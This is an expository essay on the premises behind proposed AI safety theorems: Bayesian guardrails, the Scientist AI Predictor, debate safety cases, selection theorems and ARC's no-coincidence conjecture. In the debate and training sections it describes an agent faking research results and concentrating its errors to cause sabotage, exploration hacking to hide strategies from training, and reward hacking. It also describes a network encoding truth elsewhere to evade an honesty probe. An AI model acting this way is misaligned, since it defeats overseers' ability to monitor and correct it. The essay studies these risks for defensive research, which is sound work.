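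Sometimes the posterior doesn't settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a learner who watches a fair coin being tossed but considers only two theories, that the coin favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. If each theory gives its favoured side a 90% chance, seeing three more heads than tails makes the first theory 729 times as credible as the second. A fair coin will repeatedly produce such leads in both directions, so the learner keeps swinging between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

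A 2026 forum note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that checking realizability amounts to solving the safety problem. For a system that works in open-ended settings, someone would have to verify that its list of models includes a correct model of everything relevant to harm, and the note argues that anyone who could do that would not need the theorem. It calls the premise and the guarantee "co-circular", but accepts that the theorem is a real result and that Bengio and colleagues state the premise openly.

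Logically, the charge is too strong. Realizability isn't an assumption about whether any action is safe, and it doesn't require anyone to know which theory is true. In the pump example, the designers need to know only that the truth is A, B or C, and the safety guarantee then follows from the theorem.

Designers can also make realizability credible without checking any particular model, by making the list of theories enormous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related system. Its theories may use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which can express every known scientific model. But a long list makes the guardrail less useful, because α has to be smaller than the true theory's prior. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, a theory that takes 1,000 bits has a prior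 of about 10⁻³⁰¹. With α that low, the shortlist would include very many theories that wrongly predict disaster from harmless actions. The designers would also need to know roughly how low the true theory's prior is to choose α.

The note has a point in practice, because a guardrail is useful only if the list of theories is fairly short and someone has a reason to believe that the true one is on it. Data can expose some omissions. If C is missing from the list, the best remaining theory predicts the light at 40% of checks, and after a few hundred checks chance couldn't plausibly explain a figure of 60%. But data can't separate two theories that agree on every observation so far and differ only about an action that nobody has tried, and a guardrail matters most in those cases.

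The note also says, with slight overstatement, that no guarantee remains, even an approximate one, if realizability fails. The proof still works with α halved if some theory on the list never underestimates harm and always gives the observations at least half the probability that the truth gives them. But this helps only with small or temporary errors. If a theory is slightly wrong at every check, the probability it gives the observations will eventually fall below half the true probability, or any other fixed fraction of it.

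The theorem also requires harm to be a yes-or-no event to which every theory can assign a probability. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to get such an event from instructions in ordinary language. The records of harm may also be wrong. "Harm occurred" and "the records show harm" are different theories that fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records, after which the second fits better. If the designers count tampering as a harm, the guardrail may block the first attempt.

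Finally, the theorem assumes that the guardrail calculates the posteriors exactly, which is impossible for a rich list of theories. A neural network would have to estimate them, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit the network's mistakes.

### Training a predictor without rewarding consequences

The 2026 paper addresses another risk of using a neural network, which is that training might produce one that has its own goals and gives false answers to achieve them. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called the Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, is a network trained to estimate how probable statements are given a fixed dataset. The dataset separates facts from reports. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society made some claim in 2025, but would not record the claim itself as a fact. This should teach the Predictor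 to estimate whether a claim is true instead of imitating people who make it.

Training rewards the Predictor only for approximating the Bayesian posterior, not for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call such training consequence-invariant. In deployment, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event, H, compared with withholding it. (For a probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).) If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

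The guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates, so it can fail if the Predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, calculated under the ideal posterior, by more than a fixed limit compared with never answering.

The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the ideal posterior. It uses two numbers:

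- R_shell is about networks before training, when their weights are random. In each band, some share of these random networks is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such share.
- C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous share within any band, at any step.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training, the chance of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. The proof is an average over the bands. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which C_bad is 50:

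| Loss band | Chance that training is in this band | Dangerous share before training | Highest dangerous share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 50 in 10 million |
| Middle | 30% | 4 in 10 million | 200 in 10 million |
| Low | 60% | 2 in 10 million | 100 in 10 million |

Weighting the last column by the chances in the second column gives a total risk of at most 125 in 10 million. The theorem applies the worst band's figure to every band, which gives 200 in 10 million, or one in 50,000. If C_bad were a million, the limit on the risk would be 40%, and above 2.5 million there would be no guarantee.

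Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra given the limit on C_bad. With a single band and the smallest possible C_bad, it shows only that the dangerous share after training equals the share before training times the factor by which training changed it. The case for safety therefore depends entirely on the arguments that the initial share and this factor are small.

For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at first. Such harm might require 100 wrongly approved replies for each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

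They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because one mistaken belief could cause all 10,000 errors at once. A Predictor that considers flattery harmless might approve all the replies, and if 1% of Predictors held that belief, R_shell would be at least 1%.

An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question the Predictor might answer. If there are 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them matter for the harm, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, then those 100 dimensions account on average for 1% of the arrow's squared length. The chance that they account for 10% or more is below 10⁻³¹³. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can fail if the harmful errors lie along directions in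 which Predictors can vary a lot without changing their loss. A shared mistaken belief might produce such a direction.

The argument that C_bad is small is that dangerous Predictors are rare and training receives no signal about consequences that could guide it towards one. Training could still favour them by accident if danger correlated with something that does affect training, such as the shape of the loss around a network. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this by comparing networks with similar losses and checking whether such features predict proxies for danger, but they don't report having run the test.

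Their section on falsifiability describes a way to refute a claimed value of R_shell. Researchers would train many networks from independent random starts, group them into bands by loss and search for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would count against the claim, but finding none would not establish it. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 networks in a band is dangerous, researchers would need to draw about 3,000 at random, and a flawless test would have to find none of them dangerous. Lowering that limit to one in 10 million would take about 30 million networks. R_shell also concerns random, untrained networks, which almost never have a low loss, so researchers would need special sampling methods to study the low-loss bands.

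The safety case also requires the ideal posterior itself to be safe when used with the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate assumption because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the increases added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. Because the theorem uses the ideal posterior to judge harm, it doesn't cover hazards that the dataset doesn't reveal.

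The developers must also keep consequences out of training, which Bengio and colleagues say is hard to verify from a system's behaviour alone. The guarantee does not cover agents that people build around the Predictor. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises this objection to an earlier version of the proposal, arguing that no theorem about training can show that nobody will turn the predictor into an agent.

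### A safety case based on debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue about a question, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that people can judge a debate about a question too hard for them to answer directly.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a developer would have to show in order to rely on this. They imagine an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a research paper, and then the developers reset everything. The sketch rests on four claims:

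1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do noticeably better by changing strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. This fraction stays small in use, because debates continue to evaluate every action and the developers keep retraining the agent.
4. An agent with so few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

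The fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting, where sabotage takes many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, one in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of sabotage in a run is about one in nine million. But if one run in a hundred contains 100 bad actions and the others contain none, the average is the same and the chance of sabotage is one in a hundred. An agent trying to sabotage the research would concentrate its errors this way. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about what each error achieves, but their argument also requires that the resets stop the agent from coordinating its errors across runs.

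### Prover-estimator debate

The second claim needs a theorem about the rules of the debate. Early versions of debate had a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, can run Miller's test and learn that the number is composite, but to win he has to say which range contains the factor. That would mean factoring the number, which is infeasible, so he can only guess. If Alice keeps dividing the range he picks into ten, his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is one in ten billion.

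*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the subclaim she picked until a person can judge what is left. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains an amount that depends on the size of the error.

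In the example, Bob can give each of the ten subclaims a probability of 0.9. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range and says that Bob's probability is too low, she gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1, so on average she gains nothing.

The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a certain minimum average payoff, whatever Bob does, as long as she can answer all her subclaims and her argument is stable. The payoffs grow each round, so once Bob's false estimates count against him, Alice gains more than she lost earlier. The theorem also shows that for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, with not much more computing power than hers, who limits her average payoff to little more than that minimum times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Together, these results make honesty Alice's best strategy.

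Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ*e* whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *e*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. The majority changes only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. Bob could then give each true subclaim a probability of 0.9 and still claim that the conclusion is certainly false, with little penalty. Mathematical proofs are often this fragile, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean.

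The theorem needs strong versions of these premises. Suppose ρ is 4 and the argument is three levels deep. The theorem then guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if her arguments are stable on all but about one in 25,600 questions and her subclaims are answerable just as often. Training must also bring the debaters to within about 1/25,600 of an equilibrium, measured in payoff.

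If Alice has no stable argument, the conservative rules keep her from winning reliably even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. A later paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), likewise describes the result as a solution only for problems that people can divide stably into subproblems.

The proof that a suitable Bob exists doesn't provide a way to train him. It starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely and corrects him whenever Alice could tell his estimates from the truth. The number of corrections is limited, so the final Bob is not much more complex than Alice, but correcting him requires the true answers, which nobody has. The limit on Bob's complexity also grows quickly with the number of subclaims per round, containing a factor of 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion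 for ten.

An early version of the theorem, which defined stability with conditional probabilities, was wrong. Three of the researchers later found the error and replaced the definition with the present one. Buhl and colleagues had based their sketch on this form of debate before its first publication, so anyone who relied on the sketch in 2025 had reason to doubt the theorem as well as its premises.

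### What debate assumes about training and judges

Buhl and colleagues consider the premise about training a major gap. The debaters might engage in exploration hacking, avoiding certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Training would then seem to have finished although the debaters were far from the best equilibrium. The sketch requires an "exploration guarantee" against this, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get one. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob against a fixed Alice and see whether her reward falls. They also have no good evidence that ordinary training won't get stuck.

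The judges have to be free of large systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but debaters would learn to exploit a bias. The theorem doesn't protect against this, because its standard of correctness is human judgement. A judge who sees only the last subclaim could also miss that Alice used a word in different senses in different parts of her argument. People can't judge every debate, so the sketch relies on an AI system that imitates their judgements, which adds the premise that the imitation is accurate.

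Several experiments from 2026 bear on these premises:

- *Training.* *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary training on feedback from an AI judge. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing the task well. But the researchers still expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge by default, unless the rules restrict what they can do. They also warn that their judge was similar in design to the system it judged, unlike a person overseeing a superhuman AI.
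- *Weaker judges.* *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate improved the rewards a weaker AI judge gave to a stronger system. It also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the overseen system became stronger.
- *People and imitations.* In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people corrected their judgements after debates and weaker AI judges did not. This supports the premise about human judges but is bad news for the premise that an AI system can stand in for them.

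None of these experiments tested the whole chain of claims. The decline as systems become stronger is worrying, because debate is meant for systems that are stronger than their judges. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques", though they hope better techniques will improve it. Feakins and colleagues object to alignment safety cases in general, because developers write them to justify a finished system, whereas in established safety engineering a safety case guides the design from the start. This objection applies less to the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which prescribes how to train the agent and where to use it.

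### The world, the training process and people

The table sorts the main premises of the three arguments by what they are about:

| Argument | The world | The training process | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian guardrail | The true theory is on the list, and its prior isn't too low | None, because the theorem assumes exact posteriors | They have defined and recorded harm correctly |
| Scientist AI Predictor | The dataset reveals the relevant hazards | C_bad × R_shell is small | They choose the right H and keep consequences out of training |
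| Debate | Most questions have stable arguments, and sabotage takes many bad actions | The debaters come close to a global equilibrium and hide no strategies | They judge without large systematic errors, and an AI system can imitate them |

The premises about people are the easiest to study now, since researchers can give judges questions with known answers and count the mistakes. The results may not carry over to questions that no person can answer. Researchers can also check whether particular arguments are stable, but they might discover that a theory is missing only when an untried action goes wrong.

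The premises about training are the least secure. Nobody has measured C_bad or R_shell, and nobody has an exploration guarantee. The Bayesian guardrail avoids a premise about training only in theory, because any real version would need a trained network to estimate the posteriors. The Predictor could be that network, but the combined argument would then depend on both realizability and a small C_bad × R_shell, making it more doubtful than an argument that needs only one of them.

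## What makes a premise worth choosing

If any premise is allowed, one can prove any system safe by assuming that it is safe or by assuming a contradiction, which implies everything. Neither proof is a reason to turn the system on, and serious premises can have milder forms of the same faults.

### Circular and empty premises

Suppose a developer proves that an AI is safe if it has no harmful goals, and the only evidence about its goals is that it behaved well in tests. People had already counted those tests as evidence of safety, so the proof adds nothing. This suggests checking a premise for circularity by asking whether there is evidence for it that wasn't already evidence of safety before anyone knew of the proof. Goldbach's conjecture passes this check because the computer search for exceptions supports it, and without the theorem nobody would have thought that the search was relevant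 to the safety of a gas valve.

A premise can partly pass this test. The Bayesian guardrail's list of theories, which a critic called circular, passes to the extent that ordinary science supports it. Goldwasser and Kalai have a stricter rule, that an assumption shouldn't mention the scheme built on it. Their rule excludes a premise for its wording even if separate evidence supports it.

Assumptions that no system can satisfy together are easy to miss when several people write them. One engineer might assume that a monitor inspects every command before the valve receives it, and another that commands reach the valve without delay. If inspection takes time, no machine meets both conditions. A proof checker would then accept a proof that the machine is safe and also a proof that it is dangerous. The test is to find one real system that satisfies X. This test doesn't apply to a purely mathematical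 premise, but a theorem about a machine always has other assumptions that need it.

A premise can also be true of some systems but not of the ones that matter. DragonGod's example is the coherence theorems, which show roughly that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some quantity. Among other things, the theorems assume that the agent can rank all its options, that its ranking never changes, and that its choices don't depend on how it reached its current situation. A simple program can meet these conditions, but people don't, so a safety proof that assumed human operators met them wouldn't apply to any real operators.

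### Strength against credibility

One premise is stronger than another if it implies the other but not vice versa. A stronger premise usually makes the proof easier, but it can't be more probable than the weaker one, since it is false whenever the weaker one is.

Suppose the valve machine now has limited time. It tries the primes in order, and the valve opens if 100,000 of them fail for some even number. Goldbach's conjecture is now too weak a premise, because it doesn't limit how long the search for a pair takes. The proof becomes easy if the engineer assumes that the smaller prime is always below one million, since there are fewer than 100,000 such primes to try. The evidence for this assumption looks excellent, because the smaller prime never came close to one million in the computer search.

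But the stronger premise is false. For each odd prime *p* below one million, pick a different odd prime *q* and require *n* − *p* to be a multiple of *q*. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that infinitely many even numbers *n* meet all these requirements. If such an *n* is large enough, subtracting a prime below one million from it never leaves a prime. The same argument works for any fixed limit, so this machine would eventually open the valve even if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

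The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, introduced an exact notion of the least that one must assume. The weakest precondition of a program, for a given result, is the condition that holds for exactly those starting states from which the program is certain to finish with that result. Consider a program that changes the pressure *p* in a tank, measured in bar:

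1. Add 4 to *p*.
2. If *p* is now above 9, subtract 3.
3. Add 2 to *p*.

The safety claim is that *p* is at most 10 at the end. We can find the weakest precondition by working backwards. Before line 3, *p* must be at most 8. Before line 2, it must be at most 8, or above 9 and at most 11, because the relief valve subtracts 3 when *p* is above 9. Line 1 adds 4, so the program ends safely if and only if the initial value of *p* is at most 4, or above 5 and at most 7.

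Any other starting condition that guarantees safety implies this one. If an engineer assumes that *p* starts at or below 4, the theorem is correct but doesn't cover some safe starting pressures. Assuming only that *p* starts at or below 7 is a mistake, because a tank that starts at 4.5 reaches 8.5, doesn't trigger the relief valve, and ends at 10.5.

The weakest precondition holds exactly when the program ends safely, so it is logically equivalent to S. It still passes the test about evidence, even though it seems circular, because a gauge can measure the starting pressure before the program runs. So weakness alone is a poor guide to choosing a premise. The calculation is useful here because it turns a claim about the end of a run into one that an engineer can check at the start.

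For programs with loops, no general method produces the condition in a form that people can check. For the original single-lock machine, the weakest premise that guarantees safety is Goldbach's conjecture itself. For a large neural network, the exact condition might be as complicated as the network.

### Starting from minimal preconditions

DragonGod proposed choosing minimal preconditions that describe our universe, proving what follows from them, and then adding conditions to get stronger conclusions. Researchers would also try to combine and generalise existing theorems.

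Weak premises may yield only weak conclusions. DragonGod accepted this for the early theorems, noting that minimal conditions would probably hold in other universes too and that we might not learn much about ours from them. In the tank example, we can prove, without assuming anything about the starting pressure, that the program raises it by at most 6 bar. This alone doesn't show that the tank is safe, but it does when combined with a gauge reading of 4 bar or less.

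A theorem about harm to people will need many additional specific facts, such as what poisons people and how operators react to an alarm. Once researchers add these, the premise may be as strong as one they could have assumed at the outset. But they would at least know what each assumption contributed and which theorems still apply if one of the assumptions turns out to be false.

### Refutation, sharing and optimisation

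A premise should be precise enough that someone could refute it. In *SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited* (January 2026), Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues proposed a way to produce short certificates that a claim is correct, which anyone can check without asking further questions. Their security proof relied on two premises, a standard assumption, such as the hardness of learning with errors, and a new conjecture about polynomials.

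Some polynomials are combinations of others. For example, *x*³ − 1 is *x* − 1 multiplied by *x*² + *x* + 1. The conjecture was roughly that, in certain cases, if such a combination exists, one exists whose multipliers don't have enormous coefficients. In slides for a talk on *SNARGs for NP & Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited*, Mathialagan, Devadas and colleagues promised the audience an open problem to solve.

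The conjecture lasted less than five months. In May, *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) gave a counterexample whose core idea came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three days later Lombardi, who had helped propose the conjecture, submitted *Counterexamples to the Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis* (2026), which gave several more, including some to variants that would also have served the proof. The counterexamples don't break the scheme, because the theorem showed only that the scheme is secure if the conjecture is true. But the scheme's security proof now rests on a false premise. This result is disappointing, but it came quickly. A vaguer conjecture might have survived for years because nobody could say what would count against it.

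It also helps if many proofs share a premise, because more people then have a reason to try to refute it, although a mistake in it also affects more results. In statistics and cryptography, many results about which problems are hard rely on the low-degree conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that if simple polynomials can't distinguish pure noise from noise with a hidden pattern, then neither can any comparably fast algorithm that tolerates some extra noise. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* refuted one form of it in 2025. The proofs about polynomials still hold, but the step from polynomials to all fast algorithms became less certain in many papers.

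For AI, the system's own optimisation also shouldn't make the premise false. A commenter on DragonGod's post gave an example. Suppose researchers find a direction in a network's internal activity that reliably shows whether the network treats a statement as true, and then train the network so that its answers always agree with that direction. Training might produce a network that always tells the truth, or one that encodes the truth somewhere else. The commenter expected the second outcome to become more likely in more capable networks, which have more ways to encode the same information.

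Mike Winer draws a similar line between models and nature in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026). Training has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised nature that way. By this standard, a premise about how often users ask for homework help is safer than one about a network's internal reasoning. Even premises about nature aren't completely safe. The usual theory of gases assumes that molecules move independently before they collide, and an AI with fine enough control over matter could in principle arrange for them not to.

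### Selection theorems

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety in which researchers look for mathematical results about capable agents of any design. One hope is to prove what the researcher John Wentworth calls selection theorems, which show that if a process such as evolution or training selects for success at certain tasks, the resulting agents must have certain properties.

An early example is the good-regulator theorem of 1970, which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a more exact result. Its premise is that the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible performance, stays below a limit across a wide range of multi-step goals. Anyone can then extract an approximate model of the environment from the agent's behaviour. The model becomes more accurate as the regret falls or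 the goals get longer.

The proof uses either-or goals. For instance, we could give a robot ten tries at a door and ask it to choose whether to aim for more than six openings or at most six. If the door opens on 70% of tries, a competent robot chooses "more than six". If we move the dividing line to seven, it chooses "at most seven". The switch shows that it expects about seven openings, and longer series of tries give a finer estimate.

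Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extended such results to agents that see only part of their surroundings and do well on average instead of on every task. These agents must also have a memory that works like a set of beliefs about what they can't see. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies what agents must store in memory to act well when they don't know which environment they are in.

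The premise does well on the test for circularity, because good scores on difficult tasks are evidence of competence, not safety. It may also become more nearly true as systems improve, which is what DragonGod likes about such theorems. The conclusion is the weak part, because a dangerous agent needs an accurate model of the world as much as a safe one does. An extracted model could show what the agent expects its actions to cause, but a safety proof would need a further theorem about what the agent is trying to achieve. DragonGod hoped for theorems that would let developers design training to select for safety, but none of these three results does that.

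### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth also proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the world has natural summaries, which keep only the information that is relevant far away, and that most capable minds learn roughly the same ones. The concept of a tree is an example, since it lets people predict a great deal without tracking every leaf. If human concepts are natural in this sense, an AI probably has them too, and a specification written in human terms could refer to something that exists inside the AI.

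In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell published a theorem about when one mind's concepts translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about 2,000 flips of a bent coin, but explain them differently. Bob's model contains the coin's bias, a number you can estimate almost exactly from either half of the flips. Alice's model contains some other quantity, and if you know its value, seeing the first thousand flips doesn't help you predict the second thousand. The theorem implies that Alice's quantity determines Bob's, at least approximately.

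If we treat the approximations as exact, the two halves are independent once we know Alice's quantity. But each half alone still reveals Bob's number, so both must always give the same value for it. Independent sources can always give the same value only if that value is already fixed, so Alice's quantity must determine Bob's number.

Wentworth and Lorell also showed that, without further constraints, no weaker conditions guarantee such a translation. The mathematical part of the hypothesis is therefore well supported. Whether people's concepts meet the conditions is an empirical question, and the evidence is indirect. Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, but similar training data alone might explain this. A safety specification would also need concepts such as "harm" and "consent", which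 are harder cases than "tree" because they depend partly on what people think of them.

### Weaker conditions than realizability

The Bayesian guardrail failed when the true theory was missing from its list. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, replaces complete theories with partial descriptions. Each description allows a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. The premise then requires only that some description on the list be true, even if it leaves much unspecified.

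In the pump example, such a description might be that the warning light can behave in any way, but that full power bursts the pump with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. This is true if the actual probability is 0.3, even if no theory on the list predicts the light correctly. Suppose running at full power earns 10 points if the pump survives and loses 20 if it bursts, while half power always earns 4. In the worst case, where the probability of a burst is 0.4, full power earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points on average, so the agent chooses half power. If the actual probability were 0.1, full power would have earned 7 on average, so the agent would earn 3 points less because it relied on the weaker premise.

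A designer can always make the premise certain by including the description "anything may happen". On its own, that description gives the agent almost nothing to work with, and the same objection applies to minimal preconditions. Useful descriptions are more specific without being complete, and someone still has to write them.

In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on how much reward such agents lose while learning, for fairly general classes of problems. They didn't address how to do the calculations efficiently, so the results are far from a method for training large models. Theorems about learning from mistakes also assume that the mistakes are survivable, which might not be true of a burst pump or an escaped AI.

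The wider disagreement is about whether proofs of this sort can ever apply to real systems. In one forum discussion, a critic called it hopeless to prove that a system like MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is corrigible, largely because realistic assumptions about biased humans are hard to formalise. A defender of the theoretical approach replied that developers could choose designs that make proofs easier, and that a theory of people might not need to describe their biases in detail. Both agreed that theorems would not be enough without testing.

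### The no-coincidence principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, we would expect someone to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that aims to explain the behaviour of neural networks mathematically. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns Gowers's proposal into a precise conjecture.

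The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations that can all be undone. Each circuit takes in and puts out 3*n* bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros ever produces an output ending in *n* zeros. When *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we should expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns the final zeros into ones.

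According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit together with a proposed explanation and does two things:

- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short explanation makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation does.

This requires less than a proof, since the program may accept some circuits that lack the property. If it had to reject every such circuit, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP. Then, whenever a puzzle of a certain kind had no solution, there would be a short proof of that fact, which most computer scientists doubt.

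The conjecture is precise, but it would be hard to prove or refute. ARC suspects that, if true, it cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, in which case nobody could discharge it as Alpöge and Claude discharged the Riemann hypothesis. Refuting it outright would also prove that P does not equal NP, as long as the property is rare, because NP = coNP would then make the conjecture true. Critics can still look for a refutation that relies on a hardness assumption, or argue that the property isn't rare. Jacob Hilton of ARC has written that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if the property turned out to be common.

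If the computational no-coincidence conjecture is true, it supports the hope that surprising behaviour in a neural network always has an explanation that a program can use, but it doesn't show that any AI is safe. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, add that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. They proposed a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. This version requires networks that give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, and they showed which networks meet that requirement. A network built from ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, gives increasingly similar outputs as layers are added. Subtracting about 0.4 from the function's result fixes this. Their result applies only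 to extremely wide, untrained networks.

The Alignment Research Center wants to use such explanations to estimate the risk of a catastrophe too rare to show up in tests. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a disaster that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the total risk by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the model. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million runs.

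By 2026 ARC had an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of random network more efficiently than sampling does, and it had opened a public contest to improve on its methods. Trained networks are much harder. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

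In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but less likely than not that finding them takes little more effort than training the network did. Most of the doubt is therefore about the second premise, which isn't part of the no-coincidence conjecture. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

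David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, became sceptical for a related reason. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains that a program with a limited budget would have to decide which parts of a network's behaviour deserve an explanation, and Matolcsi thinks nobody knows how to do this. *refuting NCP* argues against the other bet, predicting that the principle holds for many compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general. A mathematician who had criticised ARC's approach after about three months there partly retracted that criticism in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*.

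### Is it harder to state the theorem or to prove it?

In the comments on DragonGod's post, harfe thought that formulating the right theorem was probably harder than proving it, and that nobody yet knew what kind of theorem to aim for. DragonGod disagreed, claiming to have a good idea of which theorems to look for over the next few years. DragonGod hadn't stated any yet, but attributed this to a lack of mathematical training rather than the difficulty of the task.

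ARC's experience supports harfe. Before it settled on reversible circuits, ARC tried a conjecture about counting triangles in random networks of points and lines, which turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason. It then considered circuits that output 1 for every input. That failed because many random circuits do this anyway, and because a checking program could try a few inputs and ignore the explanation. A third version, about circuits that never output all zeros, still had the problem that random circuits don't behave like random functions. ARC's first statement of its principle about competing with sampling allowed an "explanation" to qualify by just containing the answer. ARC changed the wording so that the explanation has to help with many randomly chosen questions, but it still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", the word that excludes ordinary sampling.

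AI has probably strengthened harfe's position since then. A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may well be able to prove a properly stated safety theorem, but it would prove a badly stated one just as readily. The same models also make a bad statement less of a setback, because they can find its flaws sooner. The conjecture about polynomials is an example, and ARC has said that it would revise its own conjecture if someone found a similar trick that made it trivial.

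## Testing the premise or testing the system

Once someone has proved "if X then S", evidence for the premise X also counts as evidence for the safety claim S. This helps only if X is easier to establish than S, and sometimes X is harder.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a system faces *n* independent tests, each with the same unknown chance *p* of failure. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. If *p* is 3/*n*, this comes to e⁻³, or about 5%. A clean run therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Getting that limit down to one in a million takes about three million clean tests. If one of the three million fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 in a million. Establishing the one-in-a-million limit with 99.9% confidence takes about seven million clean tests.

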